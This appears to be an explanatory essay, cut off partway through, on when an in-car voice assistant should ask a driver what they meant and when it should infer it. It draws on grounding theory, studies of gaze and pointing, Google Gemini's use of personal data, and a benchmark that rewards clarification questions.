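# When an in-car AI assistant should ask what the driver means and when it should infer it

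## Ambiguous requests in a car and the assistant's possible replies

An in-car voice assistant carries out spoken requests from the people in a vehicle to change a setting in the car, start a route, play music, send a message or answer a question. Drivers talk to it much as they would to a passenger, briefly and with divided attention, and much of what they say has more than one possible interpretation, or *reading*. An *ambiguous request* has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions, or leaves out a detail the assistant needs. The assistant can then guess, ask, or hand the task back to the driver. People who design and study these systems disagree about which it should do. Some want it to act on the most likely reading, and others want it to ask whenever it is in doubt. A third group wants it to compare the expected downsides of acting and asking, and a fourth wants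 certain functions excluded from voice control.

Requests that are about equally vague can differ in how much harm a wrong guess does and how soon the driver would notice it. If the driver says "Play something by Queen" and the assistant picks a live album instead of the greatest hits, the driver hears the mistake within seconds and either puts up with it or complains. A wrong guess about "navigate to Springfield" can go unnoticed for longer. A driver in St. Louis might mean the Springfield in Illinois, about a hundred miles to the north-east, or the one in Missouri, roughly twice as far to the south-west, and someone who pays little attention to the map may drive a long way before finding out. "Turn off the lights" may refer only to a lamp over the back seat, but at night the assistant may also turn off the headlights. In *师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai,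 黄 (2026) describes a crash that began with such a mistake in a Lynk & Co car.

Most new cars can take such requests. In China, about 84.7 per cent of new cars had a voice system in 2025, according to an industry study cited by 黄. In the United States, GM (2026) announced in April that it would offer Google's conversational AI model Gemini to about four million vehicles already on the road. Gemini keeps track of the conversation, takes two tasks in one sentence and accepts changes such as "Actually, make that a coffee shop with outdoor seating". GM's own OnStar AI Assistant, due first in the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq in the months after its October 2026 launch event, has more access to the car's systems. It lowers the cabin temperature when the driver says "It's getting warm in here", reads live data such as tyre pressure and projected range, and brings in a human advisor when it has no clear answer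 (Dnistran, *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*). It can also turn on the dome lights, according to Perez's *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car*, which contrasts it with typical assistants that handle navigation, music and general questions. iPhone owners who use CarPlay, Apple's system for running phone apps on the car's screen, gained Gemini inside Google Maps in October (Dnistran, *Google Maps Is Getting Gemini AI In CarPlay*). The Gemini app itself followed on 11 November, when Daryanani's *Talk it through with Gemini, now on Apple CarPlay* (2026) recommended it for brainstorming, inbox catch-ups and daily briefings. In a 2026 J.D. Power survey that 黄 also reports, owners of new electric and hybrid cars in China still complained that voice systems failed on long commands, lagged and conversed stiffly.

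### Where the ambiguity comes from

The simplest source of ambiguity is a word that fits several things. "Springfield" is the name of many towns, and "the lights" in a car may be the headlights, the fog lights, the dome light, the reading lamps or the coloured strips in the doors. Adding "all" may not make the meaning clear. According to 黄, the carmaker Zeekr admitted that on some of its models a command such as "turn off all the lights" could also switch off the exterior lights. The assistant took "all" literally, but a human passenger would have taken it to mean all the lights in the cabin, because nobody driving at night wants the exterior lights off.

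Other requests leave something out. A driver who says "book the car in for a service" has given no date, and the assistant cannot act until it has one. "Play something by Queen" names no song, but the wording doesn't show whether anything is missing. The driver may be leaving the choice to the assistant, in which case any Queen song will do and there is nothing to ask about, or may have yesterday's album in mind.

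A request can also be ambiguous because its meaning depends on the scene or on earlier talk. "Take me to the usual place" means nothing without a record of past trips, and "turn off the lights" means one thing just after a child in the back has complained of glare and another in a garage with the engine off. Context like this removes the ambiguity for a listener who has it. *Resolving from context* here means settling on a reading from information already available, such as the car's state, stored preferences or the driver's gaze, without asking. This often takes more than one fact. If the headlights and a rear lamp are both on, the list of lit lamps isn't enough to show which the driver means, but if the car is also moving on a dark road, the driver almost certainly means the rear lamp.

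Misheard speech is a different problem, although a driver may not be able to tell it from the others. In mid-2026, a passenger on the Chinese island of Hainan posted a video from a hired seven-seater whose driver kept telling the car to close the sunroof in a downpour. The command was unambiguous, but nothing happened. Everyone got wet, and the driver eventually closed the sunroof by hand. An engineer whom 黄 consulted blamed noise from the rain, wind and engine, and roof microphones that suffer from damp. Repeating a request more clearly can fix a mishearing, but "Springfield" remains ambiguous however clearly the driver says it. Mishearings are harder to handle when the mistaken words also make a sensible request. If the assistant hears "Springdale" instead of "Springfield" and knows of only one Springdale nearby, it will find no other meanings if it checks for them.

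Language technology researchers have classified ambiguity in more detail, but they disagree on the classes. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, compared four published schemes. They found the same question, about the real name of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film, under "aleatoric" ambiguity (output left uncertain by missing specifics) in one scheme and under "literal versus implied" meaning in another. They propose three classes. *Syntactic* ambiguity arises when a sentence has two grammatical structures, as in "find a charger near the hotel with a restaurant", where either the charger or the hotel may have the restaurant. *Semantic* ambiguity lies in the meaning of a word, a phrase or the whole sentence, and *contextual* ambiguity comes from missing background. These classes are useful for finding ambiguity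 but less useful for deciding what to do about it. They describe the wording and not the consequences, so a request for music and a request about headlights can fall in the same class.

### Six possible replies

The following table lists the assistant's options for the driver in St. Louis, assuming it rates Illinois as the more likely of the two Springfields.

| Reply | What the assistant does after "navigate to Springfield" | What it leaves to the driver |
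|---|---|---|
| Act silently | Starts the route to Springfield, Illinois, without comment | Noticing from the map or the road signs that the route is wrong |
| Act and announce | Starts the same route and says "Heading for Springfield, Illinois" | Objecting, if need be |
| Confirm | Asks "Springfield, Illinois?" and waits | Saying yes or no |
| Ask a clarification question | Asks "Illinois or Missouri?" and waits | Recalling the options and naming one |
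| Postpone the question | Guides the car out of the side streets and asks at the next red light | Answering later, at an easier moment |
| Decline and point to the manual control | Says that the driver can enter the destination on the screen once parked | Doing the task by hand |

A *confirmation* is a yes-or-no check of a single reading before the assistant acts on it, and a *clarification question* asks which reading the driver meant. Either one takes an *exchange*, meaning one question from the assistant and the driver's answer. Confirmation is quicker when the assistant's best reading is right. When it is wrong and the driver says only "no", rather than adding a correction such as "no, Missouri", the assistant has to ask a second question. Dnistran describes a confirmation in Google's demonstration of Gemini in CarPlay. The driver asks for the park with the view of the skyline and the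 Space Needle, and Gemini names Kerry Park and asks "Would you like me to navigate there?" while the map already shows the route.

To *act and announce* is to act on the best reading of the request and tell the driver what the assistant is doing. The driver can object if the guess is wrong and doesn't need to answer if it is right. However, this treats silence as consent, and a driver may be silent because they were busy joining a motorway and missed the announcement. A wrong guess stands until the driver makes a *correction*, which is anything they say or do to undo or change the action. Acting silently also relies on correction, but the driver can notice a mistake only from the action itself. That is enough for music but may not be for a route, and a driver on a well-lit street could take some time to notice that the headlights had been turned off.

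Postponing a question works only while every possible meaning calls for the same next step. A driver going to either Springfield must first leave the car park, so the assistant can wait a minute or two before asking which one. "Turn off the lights" has no shared first step, but waiting is harmless if the assistant changes nothing in the meantime. At worst, a lamp stays on for another half minute. Declining the request avoids any wrong action, but the driver then has to look at the controls and do the task by hand. This is little trouble when the control is a familiar switch near the wheel, but declining is a poor choice when the driver would have to type a town's name into a touchscreen.

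Tanjim and colleagues rank the options for systems that answer questions in text. They rate silently rewriting the user's question as high risk if the rewriting is wrong, because the user is unaware of it. They rate an answer that covers every reading as low risk and a clarification question as no risk. These ratings fit a car less well. Covering every reading rarely works there, since the assistant could read out both Springfields but could not take the driver to both, and covering every reading of "turn off the lights" means turning them all off, which is the dangerous outcome. The "no risk" rating for a clarification question refers to the risk of a wrong answer, which is a fair measure for a person looking at a screen, who needs only a few seconds to read the question.

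### How people establish that they have understood each other

People have to choose among similar replies whenever someone speaks to them. The psychologist Herbert Clark and several co-workers studied how people choose, and much later work on spoken dialogue has used the vocabulary from three of their papers. Their central term is *grounding*, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose.

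Uttering a request is only half of making one. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. They argue that until Alan confirmed the question, he had spoken an interrogative sentence but had not managed to ask Barbara anything. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, had already modeled this process in two phases. In the *presentation phase*, one person offers an utterance, assuming that evidence of a certain strength from the partner will show that the partner has understood. In the *acceptance phase*, the partner gives that evidence. The process ends when both believe that the partner has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". On this account, a driver who says "navigate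 to Springfield" has completed only the presentation phase. The request is complete when the assistant has shown how it interpreted the words and the driver has not corrected it.

A listener can be in one of four states. In state 0 she has not noticed that anyone spoke, in state 1 she noticed but did not hear correctly, in state 2 she heard correctly but did not understand, and in state 3 she understood. The assistant in the soaked minivan on Hainan never got past state 0 or 1, whereas an assistant faced with the two Springfields should be in state 2. But the states describe what the listener believes about her own position, and she can be mistaken. An assistant that picked one Springfield without noticing the other would place itself in state 3 and have no reason to ask.

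What counts as evidence of understanding varies in strength. Clark and Schaefer distinguish five kinds and grade them, roughly, from weakest to strongest:

1. continued attention, as when the listener keeps looking at the speaker;
2. starting on the relevant next contribution, such as the answer to a question;
3. an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh";
4. a demonstration of what the listener has understood, for instance in a paraphrase;
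5. a verbatim display of what the speaker said.

An assistant that silently starts a route gives the second kind of evidence. "Okay" is the third kind, "Heading for Springfield, Illinois" is the fourth (demonstration), and repeating "navigate to Springfield" word for word is the fifth (verbatim display). When a request is ambiguous, the driver needs a demonstration, even though it ranks below a display, because it shows which Springfield the assistant has chosen. A verbatim display shows only that the assistant heard the words, which is why callers to directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time in the British calls that Clark and Brennan cite.

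Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, as well as for signs of trouble. Speakers who looked only for signs of trouble would often assume they had been understood with little justification. When the assistant acts and announces what it is doing, its only evidence of understanding is that the driver has not protested. Clark and Schaefer propose that each piece of positive evidence needs only weaker evidence to accept it, so the chain of checks rarely runs beyond two or three rounds. For example, the assistant says "Springfield, Illinois", the driver says "yes", and the first spoken direction ends the checking.

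When understanding fails, people use methods much like the assistant's. One is the *side sequence*, a short exchange that interrupts the main one. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, one speaker asks what they should do about "this boy", the other says "Duveen?", the first murmurs assent, and the other then answers. "Duveen?" is a confirmation in the sense used above because it names one reading. It also picks out the doubtful word, whereas "what?" would have made the first speaker repeat everything. Another method is to guess and accept correction. In the same collection of recordings, a speaker who was asked who evaluates a property answered that the building society's surveyor did. The questioner said "no, I meant", and explained that the question was who sets the asking price. They dropped the first answer and had nothing to undo, because it was only a remark.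 If an assistant guesses wrong and turns the headlights off for four seconds, the driver's correction can't undo the time spent without them.

### Saving effort and demanding evidence

Clark and his co-workers explain vague speech by the *principle of least collaborative effort*: the participants in a conversation try to minimise the work they do between them, from the moment one begins an utterance until both accept it. A speaker can therefore offer a rough description and let the partner ask for more, whereas a speaker working alone would need a description that could not fail. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) lists three reasons for doing so: the speaker lacks the time to plan a better phrase, the better phrase would be too complicated to follow, or the speaker does not know what the partner will recognise. A driver who says "navigate to Springfield"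 while watching a cyclist is under this kind of time pressure, and may not know that the assistant's map holds several Springfields. On this account, the ambiguous request is ordinary speech rather than a mistake by the driver, though it is uncertain whether the assistant can do its share of the work.

In the experiment behind the principle, eight pairs of Stanford students sat at tables with a screen between them. Each student had the same twelve cards showing abstract figures, and over six rounds one student, the director, had to talk the other through putting the cards in a given order. Directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, and about 8 words and one turn in the sixth. One figure began as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended as "the ice skater". Requests for confirmation fell from 37 per cent of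 card placements in the first round to 2 per cent in the last, and the overall error rate was 2 per cent. What the pairs learned by asking early on made later questions unnecessary. If an assistant stored the driver's answer to "Illinois or Missouri?", its questions might decline in the same way, at least for places the driver returns to.

In this theory, people try to save effort, but how much they check their understanding also depends on their current purposes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs imagine someone telling a new acquaintance where he lives. She will set a high standard for having understood him if she means to go to his house, and a low one if they are breaking the ice at a party. Similarly, a driver's request for a route to Springfield calls for a higher standard than a question about the weather there, though both contain the same ambiguous name. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations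 With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of two men, Michael and Don, arranging to meet at a restaurant. They need less evidence of understanding if Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives.

The theory therefore supports both sides of the dispute about assistants. Saving joint effort is a reason to ask fewer questions, and the higher standard of understanding that a serious purpose demands is a reason to ask more. For "play something by Queen" the two considerations agree, because a low standard is enough and also takes the least effort. For the other two requests they conflict, and the papers give no rule for how much extra effort a given stake justifies. The evidence is also stronger for effort than for stakes. The card experiment measured effort directly but did not vary the stakes, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concede that their findings "don't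 bear directly" on the criterion, which they support with everyday examples. Clark and Schaefer treat the amount of evidence an utterance needs as an empirical question. The habit of repeating telephone numbers fits the idea that exacting purposes require firmer evidence of understanding, but telephone numbers are also hard to remember.

Listeners also have reasons not to ask what a speaker means. Asking takes effort, may offend the speaker, who evidently thought the phrase adequate, and may make the listener look slow. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think these pressures lead people to tolerate gaps in their understanding and sometimes to pretend they understand. Fear of giving offense or looking slow doesn't affect software, but its makers may have a concern similar to the second, since an assistant that asks too often looks stupid to the people who paid for it.

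Clark and Brennan break effort down further, into eleven kinds that change with the medium, which they call costs. The speaker does the work of *formulation* (planning the words) and *production* (saying or typing them), and the addressee does the work of *reception* and *understanding*. Both share the rest, which include starting up, changing speakers, *delay*, *faults* such as misstatements, and *repair*. Reducing one kind of effort can increase another, and the assistant's choice can be described as a trade-off of this sort. If the driver had said "Springfield, Missouri" at the outset, one more word would have spared both sides any further effort. A clarification question adds two changes of speaker, a delay, and the work of understanding the question and framing an answer. Acting silently avoids all of these but may require a repair, which can be easy, difficult or impossible. Faults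 also tend to snowball, so it is better to catch them early. Correcting the wrong Springfield takes one word in the car park, but perhaps two hours if the driver discovers the mistake near the destination.

### When one of the two is driving

The students in the card experiment sat at tables and could give their full attention to their partner's voice, so it made sense to add the two people's effort together and look for the smallest total. In a car, the two kinds of effort are too different to add so simply. The assistant's effort is computation, and a little more of it makes almost no difference. The driver's effort takes attention that is also needed for watching the road. How much this matters changes from moment to moment, and driving experiments are needed to measure it. A short question may require the least joint effort by the original measure and still be the wrong thing to ask someone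 turning across traffic. The assistant also may not need to save its own effort at all. Before speaking, it can search the trip history, the calendar and the state of every lamp more thoroughly than a human listener would find worthwhile.

Driving also makes some of the evidence of understanding less reliable. In conversation, the most basic sign that a partner is following is unbroken attention, which people show largely by where they look, but a driver looks at the road whether or not they are listening. A camera can follow the driver's eyes, but the driver gets no such signal back from the assistant unless it speaks or lights up a display. In Clark and Brennan's terms for comparing media, this is closest to a telephone call, in which the parties hear each other in real time and in order but can't see each other. A screen adds *reviewability*, the chance to look again at what was said,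 but the driver has to look away from the traffic to use it.

Silence is also harder to interpret in a car. In ordinary conversation, a gap before a reply suggests that the other person has left the conversation or is implying something awkward. A driver may stop mid-sentence because a lorry has pulled out. An assistant that treated this silence as the end of the turn would act on half a request. It would also be wrong to treat silence as consent, because the driver may just be busy.

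Clark and Schaefer's contribution model is also difficult to build into a machine. By their own account, the parties can often tell at which point a request became mutually understood only in retrospect, after the next turn has passed without objection. The assistant has to choose its reply before that turn, so it can't apply the model as an analyst with a transcript can. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* discusses the model's limitations for use in a collaborative system and presents an approach that accounts for the effort of communicating through a given medium.

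Finally, under this criterion, the purposes of the people in the conversation determine how much understanding is enough, which is reasonable when they are the ones who will suffer from a mistake. But if the assistant hears "turn off the lights" and turns off the headlights on an unlit road, it also endangers the passengers and anyone coming the other way, who had no say in whether the request was clear enough to act on.

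## The view that the assistant should act on the likeliest reading

Few ambiguous requests put anyone in danger. If a driver asks for "something by Queen" or mentions that the cabin is stuffy, a wrong guess is only a nuisance. People who favour acting on the likeliest reading think designers should build the assistant around requests like these. They want it to look up everything relevant to the request, pick the reading that fits best and act on it, with or without telling the driver. It would ask only if the request were still unclear after that search.

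Drivers usually speak to the car to get rid of a task, and a question hands part of the task back. Barker (2026), editor of the British magazine Auto Express, titled an opinion column *Yes AI is clever, but I don't want a conversation*. There is some evidence of the same reluctance on the road. In *Designing and Evaluating In-Vehicle Temporal Decoupling Pointing System for Selecting External Object* (Pyun, Cho and colleagues, 2022), eleven drivers filmed 48.7 hours of their everyday driving. They put off anything that needed sustained attention until a safer moment, such as a stop at traffic lights. One driver who was resetting a destination pulled over to deal with a long list of similar place names, which was a clarification question in written form.

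The other argument is that fewer drivers have to respond if the assistant acts on its best reading. Suppose that reading is right nine times in ten. If the assistant always asks, all ten drivers must answer a question to spare one of them a wrong action. If it acts, only the tenth has to say anything more, such as "no, the other one". This works only if the tenth driver notices the mistake and can easily undo it, and if the assistant is right that often. Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini AI rollout to cars with Google built-in* (2026) reports that users of Gemini in Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on the car's screen, complain that it is too chatty and often wrong. Asking fewer questions would make it less chatty, but its guesses would then have to be better, and how much better they can get depends on what the assistant can find out.

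### Working a request down to one reading

Take an invented case. At half past five on a Tuesday, a driver gets into the car and says "Take me to the usual place." The assistant could narrow the request down like this:

| What the assistant looks up | What it finds | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| Past trips and stored preferences | Five places the driver often visits | Café, gym, supermarket, swimming pool, mother's flat |
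| Location | The car is standing outside the café | Gym, supermarket, pool, flat |
| Vehicle state | The battery has 40 km of range left and the flat is 90 km away | Gym, supermarket, pool |
| Seat occupancy | A child is in the back, and the driver has always gone to the gym alone | Supermarket, pool |
| Calendar | "Swimming lesson, 6 pm" | Probably the pool |
| Earlier conversation | Ten minutes ago the driver asked whether the pool's car park was full | Almost certainly the pool |

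Hardly any of these facts rules out a reading completely. The driver could charge the car on the way to the flat, or take the child to the gym for once. Scoring each reading is therefore safer than crossing readings off. Suppose the driver has made two trips to the pool for every three to the supermarket, so the odds of the pool start at 2 to 3. Suppose also that the calendar shows a swimming lesson on 90 per cent of pool days and 10 per cent of supermarket days. A lesson is then nine times as likely to appear if the driver means the pool, and by Bayes' rule it raises the odds ninefold, to 6 to 1. If the question about the car park is ten times as likely from someone heading for the pool, the odds rise again, to 60 to 1.

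The last figure is too high because the multiplication treats the two clues as independent. If the pool cancelled the lesson at the last minute, the calendar entry and the earlier question would both still suggest that the driver was going there. Because the clues partly overlap, an assistant that treats them as separate evidence will act on some guesses it should have checked with the driver.

CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, requires them to look things up before they ask, because a search requires nothing from the driver. However, the facts may be spread over different systems. Gadget Hacks reports that Gemini in Android Auto can use only the information available to the phone and has no access to vehicle data. If so, it could find the swimming lesson but could not detect the child in the back or check the state of the battery. "Google built-in", the version that carmakers install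 in the car itself, does have access to vehicle data. Android Authority reports that Gemini in this version can also consult the owner's manual and accept imprecise commands for changing the car's settings.

### Asking about things outside the car

Calendars and trip records don't help the assistant interpret "What's that place?" when the driver means a building across the street. The assistant needs to know where the driver is looking or pointing. Cerence (2021), a company that sells voice assistants to carmakers, advertised a product for this purpose. In its example, a driver looks at a hotel, asks what it is and then asks, "Is it expensive?"

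Misu, Raux and colleagues at Honda had tried the idea on real roads some years earlier. For *Situated Language Understanding at 25 Miles per Hour* (2014), they installed an assistant called Townsurfer in a Honda Pilot. Fourteen people drove a half-hour route through Mountain View, California, and asked about the businesses they passed. The team had entered 250 of these businesses in a database by hand. The drivers asked 399 usable questions, such as "What is that Chinese restaurant on the left?" Afterwards, the researchers reviewed a video of the drive with each driver to establish which building each question was about.

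Townsurfer began by listing every business from 50 metres behind the car to 200 metres ahead of it, and up to 100 metres to either side. In its original form, it used the words "left" and "right" to discard places on the wrong side, or the direction of the driver's face if the driver had used neither word, and then chose the nearest place that remained. It was right 43.1 per cent of the time, while a random pick from the list would have been right 10 per cent of the time. The team then made three changes:

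- Townsurfer measured distances from where the car was when the driver began to speak, and not from where it was when the speech recogniser finished. At 25 miles an hour a car covers about ten metres a second.
- It scored each place by how often buildings in that position had been the target in the other thirteen drivers' questions, instead of preferring the nearest.
- It used the rest of the description, such as the cuisine or the colour of the building, to rule places out.

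Accuracy rose to 67.2 per cent when the descriptions, the position scores and the change of timing were used together. The descriptions accounted for most of the increase, raising accuracy to 54.6 per cent on their own. The change of timing made no difference by itself but helped once the position scores were in use.

Face direction helped surprisingly little. It raised accuracy from 54.3 to 57.4 per cent for questions without "left" or "right", but the gain was not significant. It lowered accuracy from 73.8 to 68.4 per cent for questions with one of those words. Misu and colleagues think drivers said "left" or "right" because they had already looked at the building and turned back to the road by the time they spoke.

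Drivers gave more description where businesses were closer together, which fits the view that they supply what a listener needs. They gave 1.51 kinds of description per question downtown, where the average business had 7.2 others within 50 metres, and 1.03 in the residential area, where the average business had 1.9. But the researchers had asked for a full description in a single utterance, so drivers may ordinarily say less. The extra description also did not make up for the crowding, as Townsurfer was right 60.8 per cent of the time downtown and 71.9 per cent in the residential area.

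An assistant that acted on its best reading would therefore have been wrong about one building in three, even with transcripts typed by people. With Google's speech recogniser of the time, accuracy fell to 60.3 per cent. In more than half of the remaining errors, the driver's description fitted several buildings, for instance when another yellow building stood next to the target. Misu and colleagues would settle these cases by asking "Did you mean the one in front or back?" Such cases made up at least 16 per cent of all the questions, even though the drivers were trying to be clear. Identifying buildings from a moving car is harder than interpreting requests about music or cabin lamps, so the figure doesn't represent requests in general, but it shows that some requests remain ambiguous after a thorough search.

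Newer systems score higher, but on an easier task. For *Speak to the City*, a project with Mercedes-Benz, Parchami, Saberpour and colleagues (2026) sat 46 people in a parked car with virtual reality headsets that played 360-degree film of drives through Stuttgart and nearby Sindelfingen. The participants were passengers with nothing else to do, and they asked about whatever caught their interest. A neural network combined their words with the direction of their heads, starting five seconds before they spoke, which should catch the early glance that Townsurfer missed. Its first choice was right 83.33 per cent of the time, or 76.32 per cent without the words.

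Accuracy may be lower on the road. The same people supplied questions for training and testing, and the team measured accuracy on the questions it had also used to choose the final version of the network. Parchami and colleagues cite a 2024 simulator study by Gomaa and colleagues in which a system of this kind was only about 43 per cent accurate with drivers, and attribute the difference to the demands of driving.

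When the network's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right only about a quarter of the time. Asking the driver to choose between the top two buildings would therefore have failed to correct most of the errors, which favours guessing. The network's probabilities also drifted towards 0 and 1 during training, including for some buildings it got wrong. This is a problem for an assistant that asks only in doubtful cases, because it has to identify those cases, whereas an assistant that always acts only has to rank the readings correctly.

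Pointing identifies the object a person means more precisely than gaze does. *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) compared the two in virtual reality group discussions and found that pointing predicted the intended object significantly better. *I see what you mean* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment on a joint assembly task, in which pointing combined with speech located objects reliably, while gaze and head direction gave only the general area.

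In the film that Pyun and colleagues collected, eight of the eleven drivers indicated things outside the car, but not very exactly, often just saying "that" or "there" and briefly lifting an index finger. The team designed a system around this habit. The driver points roughly, the system outlines the building that fits best on the instrument display, and the driver confirms it or moves the outline with buttons on the steering wheel once traffic allows. Twelve drivers who tried it in a simulator selected the right building in 96.9 per cent of attempts and took 1.8 seconds on average. The success rate includes the drivers' own adjustments, so it does not measure the accuracy of the system's guess. While using the system, drivers kept to their lane less well at 70 km/h and held their speed less steadily at 50 km/h than when they were only driving.

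### Google's use of personal data

Google also lets its assistant use drivers' private records to work out what they mean. When Gemini began to reach Android Auto in November 2025, *Gemini is here for Android Auto* (Kim, 2025) listed finding a hotel address in the driver's email among its uses. In January 2026 Google announced Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to several of a user's Google apps (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). The feature reached Android Auto in October, and cars with Google built-in were due to get it in the months after (Bonifacic, 2026, *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*). *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) gives the example "Take me to my doctor's appointment". The request names no doctor, street or time, so it could refer to any surgery in town, but Gemini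 finds the address in a calendar invitation and starts navigation. A driver on the way to the airport can also ask for the gate number and flight status without naming the flight.

According to Google, a person's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude larger than the million tokens (word fragments) Gemini can take in at once, so software first selects the pieces that seem relevant. Gemini's guess can be no better than that selection. If the selection includes the invitation from the surgery but misses a later email moving the appointment to another branch, the destination will seem clear, and Gemini will use the wrong address without asking.

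Google is more cautious when a request goes beyond a route. Kim (2026), in *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, describes a driver who tells Gemini to order "my usual fish tacos" from DoorDash and double the order. Gemini works out what "usual" means, but the driver must tap to confirm before the order goes through. When a friend texts to ask for an address, the software finds it in the driver's messages, email or calendar and waits for a tap before replying. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes the user's part in such tasks as "the final confirmation". In the demonstration that Dnistran describes, Gemini also asked before starting the route to Kerry Park, although the driver had asked only where the park was. In the ordering and texting examples, Gemini infers what the driver means from context and asks for confirmation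 before spending money or sending a message. A tap is an awkward way to confirm in a moving car, because it requires a hand and a glance at the screen, and drivers who speak to the assistant are trying to avoid both.

### Where context misleads

An assistant's records about a driver go out of date and can be wrong from the start. When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it acknowledged that Gemini might mix up timelines, misunderstand relationships or become too personal, Android Authority reported. Gemini might, for example, assume that a parent who spends weekends watching a child play golf is a keen golfer. On a phone, this mistake leads to an unwanted suggestion, but in a car it can lead the assistant to take "the club" to mean a golf club. A mixed-up timeline can send a patient to the clinic where they had last month's appointment. A driver who changed gyms three weeks ago may have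 sixty recorded trips to the old gym and six to the new one, so an assistant that relies on trip records may choose the old one. Giving recent trips more weight fixes this, but the assistant may then mistake a fortnight at a holiday cottage for a routine.

Personal context also applies to only one person, and a car often holds several. "My doctor's appointment" is clear only if the assistant knows who is speaking. If a couple share a car that is connected to one partner's phone, a request from the other may bring up the wrong appointment. Microphones that can tell which seat a voice comes from would help, but not with "play our usual music", which may mean something different to each person in the car. The gaze-tracking systems have a similar problem, because people differ in how far they turn their heads towards what they are looking at. Parchami and colleagues designed their network for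 a regular group of passengers, so its accuracy with a stranger is unknown.

Drivers may have good reasons to withhold the data. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) calls it an "extensive digital paper trail". Personal Intelligence is off by default, users choose which apps to connect, and Google says it does not train Gemini on their Gmail or Photos. If a driver leaves it off, the assistant has less context and more requests stay ambiguous. If a driver turns it on, these settings do not stop passengers from overhearing private information. An assistant that acts and announces has to say which reading it chose, and a driver with two colleagues in the back may not want them to hear "Heading for the fertility clinic on Oak Street". Leaving out the name protects the driver's privacy but removes the driver's best chance of catching a mistake.

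Drivers can't always tell when the assistant has guessed wrong. Someone who asks "What is that place?" doesn't know the answer, so a fluent description of the building next door sounds as good as the right one. Townsurfer's replies included a short description, such as "a mid-scale coffee shop that serves sandwiches", which would alert a driver who had been looking at a bank but not one who had been looking at another café. Unnoticed mistakes can also make the same mistake more likely later. If the assistant picks the wrong Queen album and the driver lets it play, the album goes into the listening history and becomes a likelier guess next time. A company that judges its assistant by how seldom drivers object will count that drive as a success.

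## The view that the assistant should ask when in doubt

People who think the assistant should ask when in doubt argue that only the driver knows which reading of a request is right, however good the assistant's inferences are. The assistant can consult records of what the driver has done before, but the driver may want something different now. In *ProVoice* (2026), a study of an in-car assistant that could act with more or less independence, one participant objected that automatic re-routing might override a preference for saving money or for street parking. Such preferences can change from one trip to the next, and trip records may not show them.

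The driver is also responsible for what the car does. If the assistant takes "turn off the lights" to include the headlights, the driver has to steer an unlit car and explain it afterwards. Asking "The headlights too?" leaves the decision with the driver, whereas if the assistant acts and then announces what it did, the driver can only reverse it.

If the assistant guesses silently, it also hides from the driver that it had to choose between possible meanings. Asking reveals this while the doubt is still easy to settle.

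For this reason, aviation requires pilots to repeat a controller's instructions and the controller to listen for mistakes. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* gives a hypothetical example in which a controller tells a pilot to descend to 4,000 feet. The pilot reads back 3,000, the controller misses the error, and the pilot descends into the path of another aircraft. The example supports checking where errors are deadly, but it shows that a check fails if the person who should catch the mistake isn't listening.

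### How often people ask each other

Asking is also ordinary behaviour. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded relaxed conversations between family and friends in twelve languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours they counted 2,053 occasions on which a listener signalled a problem with what someone had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Three types of question made up 92 per cent of the cases on average:

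- An *open request*, such as "Huh?", shows only that there is a problem.
- A *restricted request*, such as "Who?", picks out the part that needs explaining.
- A *restricted offer*, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to accept or reject.

"Which Springfield?" would be a restricted request, and the confirmation "Springfield, Illinois?" a restricted offer.

In all twelve languages, people tended to ask the most specific question they could. They used an open request in an estimated 39 per cent of cases under good conditions. The figure rose to 78 per cent in noise and 76 per cent when the listener was busy with something else, because a listener who has caught little of an utterance can't ask about a part of it. If the first question failed, the next one was usually more specific. A specific question takes the listener more work, but the speaker can often answer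 with "yeah" instead of repeating everything. The question and its answer together were, on average, about as long as the utterance they repaired.

If an assistant has heard "navigate to Springfield" correctly but doesn't know which Springfield the driver means, it shouldn't reply "Sorry, I didn't understand", because it can name the towns and ask which one.

The count is weaker evidence for how often an assistant should ask. It includes mishearings as well as ambiguity, and it is a rate per minute of conversation, when a drive may include very little conversation. Dingemanse and colleagues also measured effort by the length of what people said, which leaves out the attention a driver has to take from the road. Asking also works only if the driver answers. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes repairs in online discussion as widely started but often not completed, and a driver at a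 busy junction may not answer either.

### A benchmark that rewards asking

*LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at BMW and the South Korean university KAIST, tests Korean-language car assistants on thirteen measures, one of which is *clarification*. The assistant must ask about any unclear or incomplete request, and it fails if it acts on an inferred intent or assumes one scenario among several. For example, a driver who is thinking of changing the destination asks whether there is anywhere else worth visiting nearby. The assistant should ask whether "nearby" means near the car or near the original destination.

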